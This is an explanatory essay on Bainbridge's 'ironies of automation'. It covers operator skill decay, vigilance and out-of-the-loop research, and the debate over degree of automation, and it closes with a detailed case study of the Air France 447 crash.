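# Ironies of automation: how the decay of operators' skills becomes an argument for removing them

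## What are the ironies of automation?

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when engineers automate most of a job and leave a person responsible for the rest. The machine does the routine work, so the person gets little practice but still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to be when the work is hardest. The phrase comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper in the control-engineering journal *Automatica* by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. By an irony she meant a set of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Engineers automate a process partly to eliminate the problems that human operators cause, but they can end up with more of them.

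She wrote mainly about the process industries, where a plant has to keep variables such as temperature and pressure close to target values, and took other examples from aircraft flight decks. A process plant may run and shut down automatically while people still start it up and deal with anything abnormal.

An *operator* is a person responsible for a process that a machine partly or wholly runs, such as a plant controller, a pilot, a driver, or the reviewer of an AI system's work. A *human backup* is an operator whom an organization keeps to notice the machine's failures and correct them or take over. *Takeover* is the moment when control passes from the machine to the person. The ironies arise under *partial automation*, in which the machine does the routine work and a human backup remains. Under *full automation*, nobody has to detect or correct failures during the work, although people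 may still plan it and repair the equipment.

### The work nobody knew how to automate

Bainbridge started from the view, which a designer may hold, that operators are unreliable and inefficient and that a good system would do without them. Many people held that view at the time. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to eliminate human error after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators found operator errors among the causes of that accident.

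Bainbridge pointed out that designers make errors too, and that these errors can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She had no figures for this, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were hard to interpret. The larger difficulty is that designers can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with everything else, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone would do them.

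Most of the work left to the operator is monitoring the automatic system and, when it is not working properly, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Calling a supervisor does not solve the problem of lost skill, since the supervisor has probably not been practising either.

### Taking over

Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge cited studies of manual control in which process operators had to move a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators made very few control actions, and the output moved quickly and smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. Experienced operators are better at judging how far to move a control and when, but these refinements fade fastest without use. A former expert who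 has been watching an automatic controller may therefore handle the plant like a beginner. Clumsy handling also makes diagnosis harder, because if the output starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too big. Operators must also undo their own mistakes, which adds work when something has already gone wrong.

Operators need to know how the process behaves to diagnose faults and to work out new strategies for unfamiliar ones. People retrieve this knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge argues that they acquire it only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Trainees who are taught the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will not understand or remember much of it.

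An operator in manual control keeps a current picture of the plant in mind, made up less of instrument readings than of predictions and decisions already worked out from them. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. Even an operator in perfect practice would have this handicap, so it is separate from *skill decay*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice.

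When an operator has to take over from an automated system, something is usually wrong with the process, so the ordinary actions will not be enough. The operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make operators less skilled and busier when they take over.

### Living on old skills

Most of the people who monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s had previously run the same plants by hand. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

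The first monitors have years of practice making the adjustments themselves and have seen the plant malfunction. For some time they can take over tolerably well, though their skill decays. Successors who start as monitors have no chance to learn that skill on the job, because the machine now does the work through which their predecessors learned it.

A good safety record in the first years of an automated plant is weak evidence about the later years, because it includes rescues by people who trained on the old manual plant, and the new plant does not train successors with the same skills. Bainbridge made this point in a single sentence, without data, and presented it as a concern that others held, so it is a prediction rather than a finding. It can be tested, though. If she was right, human backups should get worse as new cohorts replace old ones, even where no individual has forgotten anything.

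### Watching a machine that does the job better

Monitoring is harder than it looks, because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, based on wartime and post-war research on vigilance. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants sometimes make operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

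The automatic controller can make the operator's monitoring even harder. It corrects for a fault as the fault develops, which keeps the readings close to normal and hides the trend until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully the way people do.

Bainbridge called monitoring an "impossible task", and her most serious objection to it is logical. The plant has an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it is doing the job well. If designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person can, using more factors and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify them in real time. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether the results look acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement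 was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear on what basis the operator could reject one.

That is a little too strong, because a person who is worse than the machine on average may still be right in some of the cases where the machine is wrong, provided the two don't fail on the same cases. Some failures, such as a tank overflowing, are also obvious to anyone who looks. But her argument does show that the operator's competence at the job is no longer a reason to trust their checking.

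Monitoring an automated process is a very boring job with great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire or maintain the skills that responsibility requires. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, the night operators took the process off automatic control unless a manager was there.

### The better the machine, the more training

Operators get a lot of experience of controlling the plant and thinking about it when alarms go off all day, but none when the plant almost never needs help. So the most successful automated systems, which need intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge described this as perhaps the final irony. An organization that automated to save labour has to pay for the practice that the work itself used to provide.

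Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that idea was laughable, practice on a simulator. Neither is a complete answer. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for unknown faults has to teach general strategies. She also thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow written procedures and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

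### When not to rely on a person

Bainbridge would have a plant shut itself down in an emergency when doing so is simple and cheap, although the paper is sometimes read as a plea for keeping people in control. The hard cases are processes that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight, so someone or something must stabilize them.

Whether a person or a machine should handle a failure depends on how quickly it develops. A person can do the job if the process will tolerate a delay of several minutes while they work out what is happening. When failures develop somewhat faster, an operator may gain time with responses drilled until they need no thought, which takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator and a good understanding of every category of failure. If an emergency requires more actions than a person could perform in the time available, the machine should perform some of them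 and a highly practised operator the rest. Some failures run their course within a few seconds and without warning, and "Ironies of Automation" gives the example of a pressurized-water nuclear reactor. These failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

These conditions depend on how fast the process fails and what it costs to stop, not on how much the operator's skills have decayed. In the fastest cases, Bainbridge ruled out the human because no human could respond quickly enough, and she required the automatic response to be reliable before anyone depended on it. Under that requirement, an unreliable machine could not run alone just because the operator was a poor backup.

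### How later reviewers judged the paper

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed the original ironies and looked for them in case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They also found new ones in cloud computing, where developers are tempted to bypass company procedures because computing resources are cheap, making systems somewhat less dependable. They concluded that greater reliance on technology, especially technology working near its limits, increases the need for skilled and well-practised people as a last line of defence. They acknowledge that their evidence, which came from published and reported cases, cannot show how widespread the problems are.

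Strauch, who spent his career investigating accidents at the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged the ironies unresolved and Bainbridge's paper, if anything, more important than when it appeared. He compared her predictions with accidents. In one, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered an unsuitable sea state into its automatic navigation system, raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, and left the bridge to the second mate. As the ship's turns grew larger, the mate, who did not know about the settings, switched to manual steering and set off even larger swings, until the ship heeled by 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had described nearly the same oscillation in 1983. The accident is poor evidence of skill decay, though, because the mate mainly lacked knowledge of what the machine had been doing, and the two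 captains who had caused the trouble also ran back and steadied the ship.

Accidents chosen because they fit a theory cannot show how often the theory holds, and Strauch also reports that safety has improved. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote, the most recent fatal one involving a jet had happened in 2013. He thinks better equipment, procedures, oversight and training account for much of the improvement. The ironies have not stopped automated industries from becoming safer, but we cannot tell from a falling accident rate whether operators remained an effective backup or were needed less often.

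### The step she did not take

According to *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an editorial for the fortieth anniversary of Bainbridge's paper, people in the field often cite the paper in reply to calls for fully automated systems. But the same facts can be used to argue for removing human operators. If operators are as inattentive, out of practice and short of information as Bainbridge described, they will catch few of the machine's failures and may spoil some cases that the machine would have got right.

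Bainbridge did not treat the decay of operators' skills as a reason to remove them. She expected people to stay because automating some modes of operation would cost more than the product was worth, and because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human in them. Neither reason is that the human does any good, and both can stop applying as costs fall and the public gets used to the machines.

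In *The Human Side of Automation*, the design researcher Donald Norman argues that full automation is good but that the stages of partial automation leading to it are dangerous, because the machine's success leaves drivers less able to respond when it fails. In his introduction to a later paper on partly automated cars, Norman says the danger is greatest when the job is mostly automated, and he credits Bainbridge with making the argument first. Bainbridge identified the danger but did not present full automation as the safe state beyond it. For the dangerous stages, Norman proposed designing the driver and the automation as a team.

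Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, namely that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the system. They argue that this works only when the parts do not interact. People at work keep adjusting to cover the gaps between the job as designers imagined it and the job as it is. In their example, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. If this is typical, removing a human backup also removes many small adjustments that nobody had counted as backup work. One such case cannot establish how valuable those adjustments are in a plant or a cockpit.

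An operator might be removed because the machine has become so good that a competent person could add nothing, or because the operator has become so bad that even a mediocre machine does better alone. In the second case, the machine may be no better than on the day it was installed, and automation has made the operator worse. Having a poor backup is a reason to be dissatisfied with partial automation as it stands, but it is equally a reason to restore the operator's practice, to make the process easier to stop, or, as Bainbridge was willing to say of some plants, not to build it. The case for full automation also needs a premise about how good the machine is by itself.

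## Why does watching a machine make people worse at taking over?

A human backup can get worse at taking over on three timescales. Within minutes of handing a task to a machine, people lose track of what the process is doing. Over months and years without practice, they lose some of the skill of running it. Over a generation, the operators who had that skill retire, and their replacements never learned it. These losses need different remedies. Simulator practice can help maintain an operator's skill at steadying the plant by hand, but the operator still needs a good display to know what the plant has been doing for the past hour.

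### Losing track within minutes

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on. He had people sit alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face. A pointer moved around it in small jumps, one a second, and at rare, irregular moments it jumped twice the usual distance. People had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about a sixth of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. The task takes almost no skill, so forgetting how to do it cannot explain the decline.

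Mackworth's watchers, who had nothing else to do, still caught about three quarters of the signals at the end. Most operators have other work, and they stop looking at the machine to do it. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. People check more when a machine's reliability keeps changing, but changing reliability is undesirable in a plant.

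Some of what is called "complacency" is sensible, though the word suggests a character flaw. If a machine errs once in ten thousand cases, an operator who checks every case gives up a lot of other work to find very few errors. But the amount of checking that makes sense on an ordinary day leaves the operator uninformed when the machine fails.

*Automation bias* is the related tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of weighing the other evidence. It produces errors of omission, when an operator does nothing because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, when the operator acts on bad advice. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although in interviews they insisted that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. Parasuraman and Manzey thought complacency and bias overlap, since in both cases the operator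 gives too little attention to information that would expose the machine's mistake.

An operator can also look at all the right information and still be unprepared to take over. Operators have *situation awareness* when they notice the readings, understand what they mean together and can predict what the process will do next. An operator who has lost this awareness, and so cannot step in quickly, is *out of the loop*.

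Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists to make decisions, and varied how much control participants kept. Then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Participants had no second task to distract them, and those with more automation did not report a lower workload. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss of awareness most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing of information.

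To choose an action, an operator has to work out what the process is doing and what the action will change, and then learns from the result whether that was right. An operator who watches the machine choose can skip all of this and still see that the readings are normal. People also remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Similarly, many passengers find that they don't know a familiar route as well as they thought when they first have to drive it.

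Operators can therefore be out of the loop without being tired, distracted or unskilled. A rested expert who has looked at every display may still need several minutes to work out what is going on, because they didn't have to until they took over.

How much this matters depends on what the backup has to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, distinguishes between taking over from a failing system and detecting errors in its output. Taking over requires enough situation awareness for a safe transfer of control. Detecting an error depends on whether the error is visible and whether the person checking can recognize it. A radiologist reviewing a finished report can start from the scan and take the time the case needs, while a pilot taking over has to work out what the aircraft is doing as it keeps moving.

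*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, found that multitasking slowed people's response when they had to resume control. People also took longer when they felt no time pressure, which is a problem if the fault is more urgent than it looks.

### Does more automation make the takeover worse?

If passive watching makes people worse at taking over, operators should perform worse after a failure the more the machine had been doing for them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They named it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher if a system does more of one kind of work, or if it goes beyond collecting and analysing information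 to choosing actions and carrying them out.

Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, gave tied ranks where a difference was not statistically significant, and correlated the ranks with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 would mean that the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there was no consistent direction.

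| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to resume the task by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while it worked and worsened it when the automation stopped, but the evidence for the harm is thinner. Five of the nine experiments on resuming manual control found such harm. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The correlations also show only how consistently the conditions ranked in a certain order. A correlation of −0.34 could reflect a half-second delay or a crash, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether the routine benefit outweighs the harm.

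The researchers looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In these, the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90, and the researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if takeovers matter. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation very well. But only two of the six experiments had measured performance after failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The advice may be right, but two experiments are weak support for such a precise figure.

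Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the result applies to trained crews in complex plants. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four studies run in nuclear control-room simulators between 1998 and 2009.

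In the 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when systems failed. None of them was used to automation that ran the whole plant. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop, such as poor awareness, poor performance, or an expert observer pressing a button to mark the moment. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected deterioration had not occurred. Because automation was high throughout, the study could not show whether the same operators would have done better if they had done more of the work themselves.

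The 1998 study raised doubts about the scale itself. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They could get almost any classification, depending on which devices they included and whether they counted actions or added up durations. In a real plant, a scenario with more automatic activity usually also involves a different job.

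The two remaining studies, both from 2002, varied the automation in software that guides operators through written procedures. In the first, at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they did not have to use the software. In the second, published in Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and they handled failures no worse.

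Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the procedure software kept working, and one would expect better software to help a crew deal with a stuck valve. To test the effect, the software itself should have stopped or given wrong instructions. This objection seems decisive for judging human backups, because nobody had to take over from the software. The experiment is still relevant to real plants, where trouble often starts in a valve or a sensor.

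They also objected to the measure of awareness, a questionnaire about which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered that scores on the questionnaire changed with the scenario and that it had worked well in another experiment. Their own experiment had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real difference in how crews handled failures. The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not suffered. The crews may have noticed a problem that the performance measures missed, or they may have disliked the software but managed well with it.

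Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They explain the disagreement by arguing, as they had in an earlier exchange, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks cannot predict what happens in a power plant. They may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations to rule out first. The crews had no other task competing for their attention as they worked through a procedure, and their three members could correct one another. Every scenario also contained a stuck valve, so a crew had little reason to be surprised after the first.

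Other studies in realistic settings do not settle the question. In one experiment, 20 experienced air traffic controllers did better with a conflict-detection aid than by hand while the aid worked, and somewhat worse when it failed. The second difference could well have been chance (p = 0.14), and Jamieson and Skraaning count the experiment as showing no effect. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* describes a complex control task in which more automation reduced the workload people reported, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. The lower workload during disruptions is a benefit, but it does not show that anyone could have managed without the automation.

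Laboratory experiments show fairly well that passive watching can slow a takeover, but how much it slows a licensed crew is still an open question. None of these experiments lasted long enough for anyone to forget the job, and the licensed crews already had years of experience. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are entirely right, their results don't show how the same crews would perform after ten years of watching.

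### Losing the skill over months and years

Even when operators know what the process is doing, *skill decay* makes it harder for them to control it. Suppose a vessel takes ten minutes to respond fully to a change in heating. An operator who keeps the heat on until the thermometer reaches the target will overshoot, because heat already on its way will keep raising the temperature. A practised operator cuts the heat earlier. No instrument shows the right moment, which depends on how full the vessel is and how fast material is flowing through it. Operators learn to judge it by making corrections and seeing how far off they were. Now that the automatic controller makes those corrections, operators no longer get that feedback, and their sense of timing slowly goes out of date.

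Recall also depends on use, and an operator who is out of practice may have to search for a step in a procedure or leave it out. Emergency procedures were rarely used even when people ran the plant by hand, but everyday operation kept related knowledge fresh, such as which pump feeds which line and what normally happens when a certain valve opens. Vu and colleagues describe the same loss in offices, where people come to rely on successful automation and lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity.

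Diagnosis uses that knowledge to work back from odd readings to a cause. Someone running a plant makes small diagnoses all day. If the flow is low, they may suspect that the filter is clogging, and cleaning it shows whether they were right. Someone monitoring the plant may suspect the same thing, but the controller usually compensates before anyone tests the idea, so wrong ideas about the plant can survive for years.

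Manual and cognitive skills fade differently. People retain continuous movements such as steering quite well over a long break, although the movements become rougher, as they did for Bainbridge's former experts, who had lost their fine timing. Memory for sequences of steps fades sooner, and so can the ability to work out what is happening from several instruments. Operators can maintain some cognitive skill while monitoring by predicting what the machine will do next and checking, but they can't practise hand movements by watching. A pilot who flies by hand for ten minutes in good weather practises control but hardly any diagnosis. The measured losses vary a great deal between professions and tasks.

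Operators may not notice that they have become slower, because monitoring an automatic controller feels like competent work and nothing exposes the decline while the controller is working well. People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it, so a former expert can recover much of it with a modest amount of practice.

### Never learning it in the first place

A refresher course is the wrong remedy for operators who started as monitors, because they never learned the manual skills it is meant to restore. The organization has to replace several years of experience, including the ordinary mistakes that taught earlier operators how the plant behaves. It also has to find someone to teach the newcomers, and if it waits until the last manual operators retire, nobody will be left who can tell whether a simulator exercise resembles running the real plant.

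Tests that follow individual operators will miss this loss, because the workforce can get worse while every operator scores as well as last year. To see it, an organization has to compare new operators with earlier ones at the same stage of their careers. The problem also affects offices, where Vu and colleagues report that lost knowledge is one of the things that make it hard to maintain robotic process automation, software that carries out clerical steps on a computer as a person would.

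### One takeover, minute by minute

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an automatic controller keeps a reactor at a steady temperature by adjusting the flow of cooling water. The operator ran the reactor by hand for ten years and has watched the controller run it for the last eight.

At 2:00 the cooling pump begins to fail. The controller compensates by opening the cooling valve from 40 percent to 60 and then to 80, so the temperature hardly moves. The operator is writing the shift report and has stopped looking at the valve position on the screen, because the controller has handled every disturbance since spring. This lapse is called automation complacency, and a more careful operator might have caught the fault at this point.

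At 2:40 the valve is fully open and the controller can do nothing more. The temperature climbs, and at 2:44 the alarm sounds. The operator sees that the temperature reading is too high but doesn't know why. The pump may be failing, the reaction may be speeding up, or the thermometer may be wrong, and each requires a different response. The operator brings up the last hour's readings, sees that the valve was gradually opening, and decides at 2:47 that the pump is failing. The operator spent those three minutes working out what had been happening in the reactor, which someone running it by hand would already have known.

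Now the operator has to start the reserve pump. The procedure has six steps, and the operator last used it four years ago. Their recall of it has decayed, so they spend another two minutes looking for the fourth step. At 2:50 the reserve pump is running, but the operator has also lost their sense of timing and leaves the valve wide open, which they would have known not to do eight years ago. The reactor cools too far, the operator closes the valve too far in response, and the temperature starts to swing.

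A rested expert in the same chair, who had practised on the simulator the week before and checked the temperature every few minutes all night, would start the reserve pump without trouble and settle the reactor smoothly. But because the temperature looked normal until 2:40, this operator might still begin at 2:44 without knowing why it was rising. A display showing how much correction the controller was applying would have helped more than another week on the simulator.

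Another operator notices the valve at 2:10, suspects the pump and follows every reading from then on, so they already understand the fault when the alarm sounds. But if they have not run the reactor by hand for eight years, they may still forget the fourth step and make the temperature swing. A colleague hired after the controller was installed may understand the fault just as well but have no earlier sense of timing to recover. They would have to learn when to ease the valve back while the reactor is overheating.

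## What happened on Air France 447, and was skill decay the cause?

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors of the aircraft, an Airbus A330, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots took over and stalled the aircraft, though its engines and controls were working, and they never realized that it had stalled. The accident looks like the failed takeover that Bainbridge predicted, but the evidence is too weak to show that automation had eroded the pilots' skills. The two copilots at the controls had no in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they had not learned this skill to begin with.

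### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, which reconstructed the flight from recorders raised from the ocean floor. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 UTC. The copilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 hours, was flying, and the copilot in the left seat, who had 6,547, was monitoring. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, at night, in slight turbulence near the top of a cloud layer, with the autopilot on.

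An aircraft measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three heated probes. In some storm clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heating can melt them, and the measured speed drops until the probe clears, usually within a minute or two.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autothrust, which adjusts engine power automatically, disconnected a few seconds later and left the thrust locked at its last value. The flight control computers also changed their *control law*, the rules for converting the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

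This change mattered because it removed the A330's protection against stalling. A wing produces enough lift only while it meets the air at a small angle, the *angle of attack*. If the angle grows too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and lift drops, which is a stall. This can happen with the engines running normally, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Under normal law, the A330's computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Under alternate law, which took over when the airspeed readings fell, the pilots get a stall warning instead.

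The aircraft rolled to the right, and the pilot flying said that he had the controls. He tried to correct the roll by moving the stick almost from one stop to the other, which kept the aircraft rocking, much as Bainbridge's inexperienced operators made the plant's output swing back and forth. He also pulled the stick back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate it could reach only by losing speed. The iced probes had lowered the displayed altitude by about 330 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height that the aircraft had never lost.

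At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds. He started reading out failure messages, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand display again showed a correct speed, 223 knots, about 50 less than when the autopilot disconnected.

The stall warning had already sounded twice, briefly. At 2:10:51 it started again and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft began to shake, as aircraft do when they approach a stall. Pilots call this buffet. Neither pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall.

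The captain came back at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was at roughly the altitude where he had left it but was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still up and its angle of attack above 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The two copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. He did not identify the stall either. Near the end both copilots were moving their sticks at once. The recording stopped at 2:14:28.

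### Other crews lost their speeds too

To find out whether another crew would have done the same, the BEA examined thirteen other flights on which an A330 or the closely related A340 had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on every one. All thirteen crews kept the aircraft within safe limits and later got the autopilot and autothrust back. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, except where crews descended on purpose after a stall warning.

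These pilots had worked with the same kind of automation, and Air France operated four of the thirteen flights. They probably would not all have managed if automation had made airline pilots in general unable to fly an A330 by hand.

But the BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the automatic systems, set a nose angle and thrust from memory, and then look up more exact values in a table. Four crews had not recognized that their airspeed readings were unreliable. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. Crews who described such events often said they found the warning inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing.

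The crews on the thirteen flights mostly held the nose at about the same angle, or descended a little, until the probes cleared. The longest loss of airspeed readings lasted three minutes and twenty seconds. Surviving it took restraint more than skill, and is little evidence of whether those pilots could have recovered from a real stall. We also can't calculate a failure rate from these flights, because the BEA left out several known events for which it had too little data.

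Another flight came closer to disaster in 2003, when the autopilot of an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM disconnected and both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. The pilots then pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. So the crew of flight 447 was not the only one to pull back abruptly, but among the flights that the BEA studied, it was the only one that did not undo the pull.

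### Forgotten, or never taught?

There is some evidence of skill decay. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, and on long flights the autopilot normally flies the aircraft between takeoff and landing. The two copilots had practised approaching a stall in basic training and then in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the Airbus A320, in 1998 and 2004. Air France did not repeat this training when they moved to long-haul aircraft or in refresher courses. Pilots had to remember, years later, what a stall was like and how to respond. The BEA concluded that the training did not produce the expected response reliably enough.

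An internal Air France safety report, written after several accidents and incidents, also described some long-haul pilots, and some pilots who had joined the airline without earlier flying careers, as having poor piloting abilities. But poor flying is evidence of decay only if the same pilots once flew better, and those in the second group may never have. Surveys and tests of pilots' manual skill are better evidence of how much pilots forget than a single flight is.

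Skill decay doesn't explain the missed procedure well. One copilot had practised it in the simulator six months before the crash, and the other four months before. In the exercise, however, all three speed readings failed together, so no failure messages appeared. The exercise also took place below 10,000 feet, and the crew knew what was coming. Over the Atlantic the copilots were surprised and faced a stream of messages, none of which indicated that the speeds were unreliable. They had kept up the procedure but had learned to associate it with different symptoms.

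The clearest gap in the copilots' practice was flying by hand at high altitude. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that sets off the stall warning in alternate law, which leaves little room to pull the nose up sharply. The copilots had done their stall exercises at around 10,000 feet, where pilots notice the falling speed but do not learn how thin the margin is in cruise. A simulator could not have shown them a full stall, because its makers had no flight-test data for one. The copilots got no practice on ordinary flights either, because nobody flew by hand at cruising altitude.

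Airbus's training manual said that the flight control protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. Bainbridge would have recognized the irony that the protections used to justify leaving out this training disappeared in the one situation where pilots needed it. Automation contributed to the crash in this way whether or not the pilots' old skills had faded. But this problem needs a different remedy from skill decay. Letting pilots fly by hand on approach in good weather might have kept their handling smoother, but it would not have taught them how the aircraft behaves near its ceiling.

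Training may also have misled the pilot flying. Fifty-one seconds after the long stall warning began, he said he had the impression that they had speed. He then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, panels that slow the aircraft. Theory courses for airline pilots gave stalls at excessive speed as much weight as ordinary ones, and some documents linked buffet, a shaking of the aircraft, to both. On the A330, buffet occurs only on the approach to an ordinary stall. If he took the shaking as a sign of flying too fast, more practice of what he had been taught would not have corrected that mistake.

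### Surprise and poor coordination

The BEA considered it normal for any crew to be surprised when the autopilot disconnects during a quiet cruise. The pilot flying was already uneasy. He had repeatedly raised the stormy area ahead and his wish to climb above the cloud, and the captain had gone to rest without giving him clear instructions. The captain had also implied that this copilot was his deputy, although the other copilot was far more experienced. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced copilot began to lead, though no one said so.

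Surprise explains the first pull on the stick well, but it explains the rest of the climb less convincingly. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do, and the BEA could only list possibilities. He may have been absorbed by the aircraft's rolling, been carrying out his earlier plan to climb, or had too much to make sense of.

The monitoring pilot saw the climb and called for a descent, and the BEA judged his instructions imprecise but sufficient for the moment. At that point the crew knew enough to stay out of the stall. But the monitoring pilot then went back to diagnosing the failure, probably assuming that his colleague would finish the correction. An A330 pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his stick, and in cloud at night the crew could see no horizon to show the nose rising. A minute later the monitoring pilot announced that he was taking the controls, and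 the pilot flying took them back almost at once without a word.

When the captain returned, he was out of the loop. He had been away for less than ten minutes, so skill decay cannot explain his confusion. He had missed the climb, so he had to work out without that information why an aircraft with its nose up and its engines at high power was falling fast. He would have had to ask the copilots what had happened, and there was hardly time. The BEA thought that by about 2:12 only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered.

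### What the instruments showed

The flight control computers had a check designed to detect several iced probes at once, and it worked, causing them to change the control law. But the central failure display had no message identifying the speed readings as the problem. Instead, the pilots saw a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of autothrust. The display also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could encourage a pilot to fear going too fast.

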